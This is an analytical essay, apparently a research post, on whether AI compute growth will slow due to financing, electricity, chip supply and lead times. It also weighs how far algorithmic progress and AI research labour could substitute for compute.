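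Both forecasts imply that compute will grow much more slowly. If spending grows only 5% a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.56-fold annually instead of 2.5-fold. The world's total stock would still almost double in the first year, because current sales are so large relative to the stock of installed chips. The stock's growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, would eventually fall to about half its present level.

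These forecasts may well be too low, as earlier ones were. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) set out the projections behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected total spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026, but four companies alone now plan to invest more than that. He predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would reach 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later estimated chipmakers had sold.

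### How companies pay for it

The large cloud companies used to fund their data centres mainly from the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the five largest had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while operating cash flow had grown about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

The companies would then need a growing share of their investment from outside or from savings. After t years that share is

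1 − (1.23 ÷ 1.70)ᵗ,

or 28% after one year, 48% after two and 80% after five. Starting from spending of about $800 billion a year, the gap would be nearly $400 billion a year by late 2027 and more than $1 trillion a year later.

The third-quarter results were broadly in line with this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow (operating cash left after capital expenditure) that quarter. Together with Microsoft, they still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow at Google and Meta turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's trends had suggested, although a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale also affected Google's quarter.

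Investors have so far been willing to fill the gap. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion in debt and equity by June, more than twice the total for 2025. The Decoder reports that Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. At that pace, the companies could cover the gap projected for late 2027, but the following year's gap would be about twice what they are raising now.

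The AI developers have less cash of their own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a build-out it announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic did not borrow most of this itself. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If it stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

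Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt with Broadcom's support. They asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no such support and is last in line for repayment. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is fairly convincing for the next year or two, especially as some investors lent without a guarantee, but less convincing for a downturn, because the guarantors sell chips to the same industry. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's revenue, the resale value of the chips and the guarantors' profits could all fall together. The lenders and Broadcom also have plans for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. At the price of the first deal, which covered a little over one gigawatt, the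 chips alone would cost up to about $700 billion.

Some commitments do not yet appear in capital expenditure. Meta will own 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will begin leasing them in 2028 and 2029. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and a further $152 billion of other obligations and leases that have not started. Such contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but more painful if it happens. Slok warns that a boom that adds about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year could reverse at a similar speed.

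### Signs of a slowdown by late 2026

Spending has not slowed. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. They have already spent about $515 billion, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as the third, though the companies define capital expenditure differently.

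They also plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald considers a combined $1 trillion likely. That would be a record but only 37% more than in 2026, about half the recent growth rate. With chips improving 1.49-fold, purchases of computing power would grow about twofold instead of 2.5-fold.

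Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The cut therefore suggests construction limits more than reluctance to spend. Investors were less patient with Alphabet, whose shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, though analysts were also worried about slower growth in its search business.

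Leading developers are still expanding faster than the chip supply. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the record in September 2024 was 100,000.

Computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so they can miss improvements that let the same arithmetic serve more agents.

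The final training runs of the leading models are the least well documented. Epoch AI's overview still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. On the recent trend, a run five times as large would have followed by July 2026. Developers rarely disclose the size of these runs, so a larger one may have taken place that outsiders cannot estimate. Growth in the size of final runs could also have slowed in 2025 without outsiders noticing, even while the developers' total computing power kept growing fourfold a year.

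## Electricity supply, chip factories and construction times

Even a developer with unlimited money needs factories to make its chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. The power that the chips draw is

power = computing speed ÷ efficiency,

where efficiency is the number of operations per second that they perform for each watt. Cooling and other equipment add 10% to 20% at the best large data centres and 50% to 70% at older ones, according to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The IEA, or International Energy Agency, advises governments on energy.

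Computing capacity can grow faster than electricity use because chips become more efficient. Over the past decade, leading AI chips have delivered 30% to 40% more operations per watt each year, though the IEA notes that the gains are gradually slowing. If efficiency rises 35% a year, the recent 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity would require about 1.9-fold growth in electricity use. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected a similar gap, with installed computing capacity growing 2.3-fold a year and AI's energy demand 1.6-fold.

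Longer training runs widen the gap between growth in compute and growth in power, because a run that lasts twice as long uses twice the energy but draws no more power at any moment. If training compute grows fourfold a year and runs lengthen 1.4-fold, power has to grow 2.1-fold, which is also Epoch AI's projection for frontier AI. If training compute grows fivefold, power has to grow 2.6-fold.

If the power supply stopped growing, operators could still raise compute 14- to 29-fold in ten years by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If compute grew fourfold a year, as in the earlier examples, the same increase would take about two years.

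### How much power AI would need

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that US AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. At the same growth rate, the data centres would need 500 GW by 2035. Running at that level all year, they would use 4,380 terawatt-hours (TWh), more electricity than all American customers buy today.

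The starting figure of 5 GW is probably too low. The compute forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031*, which builds on Dean's earlier projections, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. If the United States had 70% of that, it had about 20 GW. If US capacity then grew tenfold every five years, it would reach 500 GW in about 2033.

The IEA's projections look much lower at first. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November outlook projects that data centres worldwide, including conventional ones, will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, or 114 GW on average. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh.

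The IEA's projection for 2030 is close to that of Horton's source. In April the IEA projected that AI-focused data centres would use about 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. If 70% of this were in the United States and data centres used three-quarters of their capacity on average, US capacity would be about 50 GW. The 500 GW figure comes from extrapolating that growth for another five years. The IEA expects physical constraints to ease after 2030 but considers the outlook for that period much more uncertain.

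*Europe 2031* differs more from the IEA's projection. It forecasts that the world's AI capacity will reach about 370 GW by 2031. Running at three-quarters of capacity, that would use about 2,400 TWh a year, more than twice the IEA's 2030 figure for all data centres.

The gap comes mainly from how fast each forecaster expects chip output to grow. The IEA starts from the computer industry's projections of server shipments, in which yearly shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year. Chips also become faster, but the computing power of newly sold chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so the IEA's path implies a sharp slowdown. In the *Europe 2031* forecast, growth in the world's AI capacity slows more gradually, from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

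The IEA doesn't use lists of planned projects because developers will never build many of them. In Texas, requests from data centres and other large users to connect to the grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November outlook, mentions other markets where planned data centres would need more than today's peak demand. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 GW, about the same as Britain's peak demand.

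The table converts each path of power into compute, assuming that efficiency rises 35% a year.

| Path | Yearly growth in power | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant power | none | 1.35 times |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres, 2025 to 2030 | 1.25 times | 1.7 times |
| Horton, US AI data centres, 2025 to 2035 | 1.58 times | 2.1 times |
| *Europe 2031*, world AI capacity to 2031 | 1.65 times | 2.2 times |
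| Large AI data centres tracked by the IEA, 18 months to early 2026 | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |

The last row is a measurement from satellite images, which show that the capacity of these data centres more than tripled in 18 months. All three projections therefore imply that compute will grow more slowly than it does now. If returns are logarithmic, a fall from 2.6-fold to 2.2-fold growth would cut compute's contribution to progress by about a sixth, and a fall to 1.7-fold would cut it by almost half.

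The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and it projects yearly growth of half that rate from now on. This projection looks low compared with the satellite record, though electricity use lags behind capacity because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually.

### Grid connections, equipment and local opposition

In many places, a large site can wait five to ten years for a grid connection. The grid operator has to study whether the network can supply the site safely, and may have to build new lines before connecting it. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres. Better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 GW of these projects connect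 in the near term.

Equipment is also slow to arrive. The IEA says transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take an average of two to three years, and gas turbines take around five. Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government, says high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more.

Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because of an earlier bust. Developers added more than 200 GW of power plants to US grids between 2000 and 2005, but new demand disappeared. By 2005 ABB, a leading transformer maker, was closing plants and cutting a tenth of the jobs in its transformer business. Horton thinks fear of another bust is still holding back investment.

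These waits have delayed many projects. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of US data-centre campuses planned for 2026 was under construction. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. Developers announce more than they expect to build, so neither figure shows by itself that total capacity is growing more slowly.

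Local opposition to data centres has also grown. In the second quarter of 2025 it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, according to a count cited by the IEA. New York state has since imposed a moratorium on new data centres. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a large Oracle project, and the company issued a force majeure notice, which protects it financially if events outside its control delay or end the project. Google had to stop work on two sites in Finland after protests led to an environmental review. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire.

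Such decisions mostly push projects elsewhere, since a town or state can only refuse sites within its borders. But moving far from cities would be a change for developers. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, of which 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### On-site power and building abroad

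Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis after 122 days of construction, and the site has used dozens of portable gas turbines. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centres, but satellite images show that only about a fifth have started clearing land or building.

On-site gas plants need spare generators because they have no grid backup and an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW. These plants also compete for the same scarce turbines. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, which is large compared with the 53 GW average load it projects for AI-focused data centres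 worldwide. However, it doubts that on-site gas will always be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

Solar panels and batteries are quicker to make. The white paper *Offgrid AI* argues that private networks of them could let data centres expand quickly. Horton accepts this for sites of about 100 megawatts but not for gigawatt sites, which would still need high-voltage transformers. This objection is weaker if developers can spread their work across many smaller sites, which Epoch AI expects them to do more often.

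An operator can also get a connection sooner by agreeing to draw less power from the grid when supply is short. A site with batteries or backup generators can keep running during these shortages. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

Building abroad is another way to avoid a crowded grid. *Europe 2031* lists almost 24 GW of very large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and forecasts that Europe will have about 21 GW by 2031. Together these exceed current US capacity. The risks differ by country. The IEA notes that a single delay could change the outlook for some smaller markets, and data centres in conflict zones have come under attack.

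Building data centres in another country increases total computing power only if electricity supply is the limit. The *Europe 2031* forecast assumes that chip factories are already working near capacity, so each chip installed in France leaves one fewer for data centres elsewhere.

### Packaging, memory and lithography

The main bottleneck in chip production has shifted several times. In 2025 it was packaging, the final step, in which a manufacturer encloses the chip and connects it to power and cooling. By early 2026 it was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

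AI systems need more of this memory with every generation. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

A new memory factory takes about two years to start working, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts cited by the IEA think the memory industry can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. Adding a fifth for cooling and other equipment gives 30 GW of new data-centre capacity a year. If the world started 2026 with 30 GW, it would have 60 GW at the end of that year and 90 GW a year later. With efficiency rising 35% a year, compute would grow 2.7-fold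 in 2026 but only about twofold in 2027.

This conflicts with the *Europe 2031* forecast, whose present growth rate of 2.2-fold would add 36 GW in the first year alone. Either memory makers will produce more than the analysts expect, or AI capacity will grow more slowly than the forecast implies. A smaller risk is a shortage of helium, which chip factories need for cooling. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before fighting damaged its plants in 2026.

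Lithography may become the limit later. Advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print circuit patterns with very short wavelengths of light. Based on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the *Europe 2031* forecast assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute.

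Making chips for phones, personal computers and other products also requires EUV machines. If AI gets half of the machines' output, the total is 390 to 430 GW. Going from 30 GW to about 370 GW would use 80% to 88% of that share. Lithography therefore allows AI's power capacity to grow roughly twelvefold by 2031, but not to do so again soon afterwards, because even taking all of the output would only double the 390 to 430 GW total.

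### The lead-time argument

Edelman and Ho (2025), of Epoch AI, argue that growth in computing power will slow even if no supply runs out, because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know how much a far larger system will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the developer has built the system and sold its products, and then decide whether to continue. The lead time, from planning a project to using the result, therefore determines how often they can make that decision.

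Lead times grow with scale because each step requires something slower to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
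| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Edelman and Ho estimate that this grows 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth after 5.3 years, around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach that amount around 2035.

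One extra year per tenfold increase in compute can add up to a delay of several years. Suppose that each round of investment multiplies compute by 2.2 and the first round takes a year. A factor of 2.2 is 0.34 orders of magnitude, so each round takes 0.34 years longer than the one before. The first five rounds take 1, 1.34, 1.68, 2.03 and 2.37 years, or 8.4 years in total, and bring compute to about $770 billion. Growing from there to a trillion dollars takes another 0.9 years. Counting from mid-2025, OpenAI would get there in late 2034.

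Edelman and Ho list several reasons why the effect might be smaller. With better tests, investors might learn what a system is worth before anyone sells it. Companies can start applying for permits before they have funding, governments can pay to speed up construction, and robots might eventually do some of the building. Edelman and Ho also consider it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months. In the simple calculation, a trillion dollars' worth of compute would then arrive in 2032.

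Their argument applies to a company's total compute. They expected developers to keep increasing the compute in training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving those runs a larger share of their chips.

So far, 2026 doesn't fit the argument well. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending during the year, whereas Edelman and Ho expected growth in that spending to slow from 2.2-fold. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, reached 15 times the size of the September 2024 record in about two years. That is at the fast end of Edelman and Ho's estimate for a site of this size, even though lead times for turbines and transformers were getting longer.

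Investors also didn't wait to see the returns from one round before paying for the next. Anthropic's backers, for example, were planning for more than 20 GW soon after financing its first gigawatt of chips. If projects overlap like this, a longer lead time delays each project but doesn't have to slow growth, because companies can order the next system while still building the previous one.

However, overlapping projects require increasingly large bets. If demand doubles every year, a company must order four times today's volume of equipment that takes two years to arrive, and 32 times today's volume of equipment that takes five years. A supplier that builds factories to fill the 32-fold orders could be ruined if demand grows only tenfold. This risk seems a stronger reason to expect a slowdown than the possibility that investors will pause between rounds.

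One year is also a weak test of the argument. In the simple calculation, the first round takes as long as it would without the effect, so there would be little slowing before 2027 even if the argument is correct. The longest lead times in the table, for new chip factories, matter only at around $300 billion. However, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 because of late deliveries, which suggests that construction delays are already starting to limit some companies.

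### Delay or lasting slowdown

If every data centre opened two years late but capacity then grew at the old rate, compute would follow the same curve two years later. A lower growth rate is more serious, because the shortfall gets larger every year. The memory shortage and the queues for transformers and grid connections should mostly cause delay, since manufacturers and utilities can expand supply within two to ten years. But if supply keeps expanding more slowly than demand, the delays will lengthen and lower the growth rate of compute.

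Lithography and total electricity supply are more lasting limits. The IEA expects 950 TWh to be about 3% of the world's electricity demand in 2030, which implies that world demand will average about 3,600 GW. If AI capacity kept growing 2.1-fold a year from 30 GW, it would pass 3,600 GW around the middle of 2032. Well before then, AI's power supply could grow only about as fast as the world can build power plants. Compute would still grow, but more of the growth would have to come from efficiency, which adds 30% to 40% a year while present trends last.

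A legal ban could stop growth where it applies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on data centres larger than 20 megawatts, which would rule out new frontier sites in the United States but not in other countries.

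## Whether algorithmic progress can replace compute growth

Capability could keep rising after compute growth ends if the methods for using compute kept improving. Shortages of money, chips and electricity limit physical compute, but they don't directly limit those methods. Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms and data. If A tripled every year, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could, after three years, train a model that would take 27 times as many chips today.

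How much algorithmic progress would make up for slower compute growth depends on how fast algorithms are improving now and whether they would keep improving if researchers stopped getting more chips.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Several estimates put the fall at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a 2024 Epoch AI study, which found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, and a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also lists an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed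 to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues used a different method to estimate that algorithmic progress increases effective compute 3.5-fold a year. They divided the growth rate of the time horizon by its elasticity, 0.454, to get the growth rate of effective compute. They then subtracted the growth rate of physical training compute and attributed the rest to algorithms. This method counts some improvements made after pretraining, but it magnifies any error in the elasticity. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

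Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all stages of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits trend lines to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and estimates progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

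| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, pretraining only | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | | 16 to 60 |

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't let a developer reach new capabilities with the same compute. The highest estimates therefore probably overstate how much algorithmic progress would add at the frontier.

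Epoch AI's capability index, which gains 14 points a year, provides a rough check. Based on how scores rise with training compute among Llama models, a fivefold annual increase in training compute accounts for 6.4 of those points. If better methods produced the other 7.6, they had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 6.7 each year. That figure would be lower if some of the gain came from using more inference compute.

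Better algorithms alone could hardly explain a tenfold yearly gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so at that rate the gain between them would be about a millionfold, but their designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars. Developers can buy data without buying chips, so progress from better data might continue through a compute slowdown better than most other kinds, though generating synthetic data also takes compute.

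All these figures are uncertain. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, but developers with more compute may also have better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gains by about a factor of ten.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency (A) grows 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows 17.5-fold. If physical compute then stopped growing and A did not slow down, capability would rise at 44% of its old pace (ln 3.5 ÷ ln 17.5). If A grew tenfold a year instead, capability would rise at 59% of its old pace. The objection that algorithms can replace compute is therefore partly right even at the lower estimates of A's growth, but only if A keeps growing without additional compute.

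### The ideas equation

Economists often describe research with an equation in which past discoveries and current effort determine the rate of new discoveries. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is how much A rises each year. E is experiment compute, and λ measures how much more researchers discover when they have more of it. Doubling experiment compute doubles the yearly improvement if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, which could happen if experiments run at the same time partly duplicate each other.

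The exponent 1−β measures the effect of past progress. If β is zero, improvements are proportional to A, so constant research effort produces a constant percentage gain each year. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as A rises. With β = 1, the same effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and the percentage gain shrinks. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate,

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β.

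As A rises, the denominator grows. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

Steady algorithmic progress therefore needs research input to keep growing exponentially. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give figures that put λ ÷ β at about 0.95. They divide growth in A by growth in research input, which combines compute and staff at a leading developer, with a weight of about two-thirds on compute. At that ratio, A can grow 3.5-fold a year only if research input grows about 3.7-fold.

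Suppose E has been growing fast enough to raise A 3.5-fold a year, and then stops growing. If β = 1 and A is 1 when E stops growing, A is 1 + 1.25t after t years.

| Years after E stops growing | A | Gain in the latest year | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 times | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.56 times | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 1.21 times | 1.6 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 1.10 times | 2.1 |

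Algorithms keep improving, but ten years bring only about as much progress as two years did before. If training compute also stays constant, a two-hour time horizon grows to about six and a half hours over the decade, at an elasticity of 0.454. These results depend on β, which is harder to estimate than the ratio λ ÷ β. With β = 0.5, ten years bring 3.2 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

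Flat spending is less severe, because chips keep improving and experiment compute still grows about 1.4-fold a year in the long run. Algorithmic progress then slows to about 1.38-fold a year. In this version of the equation, algorithmic progress doesn't make up for slower compute growth, because it slows almost in proportion.

The equation could overstate the slowdown because it leaves out research staff. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes them, using OpenAI's staff numbers, which have grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Including staff makes little difference partly because their number has grown much more slowly than compute.

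The assumption that ideas get harder to find is well supported in older industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady improvement in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, along with studies of software and AI algorithms that suggest the same pattern. None of these studies covered AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so the worked example is an extrapolation.

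### Room to move compute into experiments

A developer whose total compute stopped growing could still increase its experiment compute, E, for a while by using less compute for other purposes, but the gain would be small. Final training runs of released models used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Moving that tenth into experiments would increase E by about 11% and leave no compute for training the next model.

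Moving the chips that serve users to research would free up more compute. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research and development in 2025, so ending all service to users would raise its research compute 1.66-fold. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and at that rate the gain equals about four months of growth. The company would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

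Capability can also rise without a larger final training run, as it did with GPT-5. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But total compute at the leading companies had grown severalfold over about the same period. This is therefore evidence that algorithms can replace larger final runs, but not that they can replace growth in research compute.

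### Gains that depend on scale

Constant compute could also slow algorithmic progress by limiting how useful new methods are. Some methods save the same fraction of compute in runs of any size, but others save a larger fraction in larger runs, so their measured benefit rises with compute even if nobody invents anything new.

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with old and new methods. They first changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.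 Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so some of them overlap.

The researchers then compared LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same scaling slope, so the later improvements saved a roughly constant fraction of compute.

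Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gave these gains:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved |
|---|---:|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total efficiency gain comes from the Transformer and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's on dividing compute between model size and training data. Both save more compute at larger scales, so Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

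Their results also show that a measured rate of progress can be misleading. They consider a series of ever larger models with the same mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. Compared with LSTMs, these models become 63% more efficient each year, entirely because they use more compute. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison there is no progress after the first model.

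Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much slower progress looks at a fixed scale. It uses a larger total from the same research, a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, which implies a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain over that period was only 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) spreads the same 155-fold gain over the years from 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling about every 18 months.

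The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides more direct evidence about progress at a fixed scale. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or 2.2-fold including better data and better use of it. Nearly all the time saved during the competition came from doing fewer operations, not from running the chips more efficiently.

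The speedrun shows that algorithms can keep improving for years at a constant model size. But contestants could borrow ideas from researchers with far more compute, and some of their tricks probably work only in small models. Chess programs similarly kept improving on ordinary computers while their developers' resources for testing grew.

The extrapolation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is also uncertain. It projects results from LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to about five orders of magnitude more compute, so a small error in the difference between the slopes would greatly change the total. Tadepalli, whose work on automated research is discussed below, quotes a figure of 6,930-fold from the same study. The study also included no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning.

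Some evidence suggests that the study understates the role of scale. Forethought cites experiments in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs over ordinary Transformers keeps growing with compute, reaching 7-fold in one study and 20-fold in another. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of two. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly in small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. However, nobody has measured how the efficiency of reinforcement learning changes with scale as cleanly as they have for pretraining.

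If past algorithmic gains depended on growing compute, progress at constant compute should be slower than the usual estimates imply. But Forethought argues that large runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible, which researchers have barely begun to explore. If compute growth slowed only after runs had become very large, many of these improvements could remain to be found. This argument is plausible and makes the size of the slowdown in progress less certain, but it isn't evidence that progress would continue at the same pace.

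### Substituting research labour for experiments

AI systems can already do some of the work of researchers. If they supplied far more research labour, they might find better methods with the same number of experiments. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for two inputs of equal initial importance is

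research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose experiment compute (K) and research labour (L) both start at 1, and AI systems raise L to 100 while K stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | none |

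If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is zero, extra labour is useless because every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test. If it is between 0 and 1, more labour helps, but output can't exceed a ceiling set by compute. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling, and good planning can replace any number of experiments.

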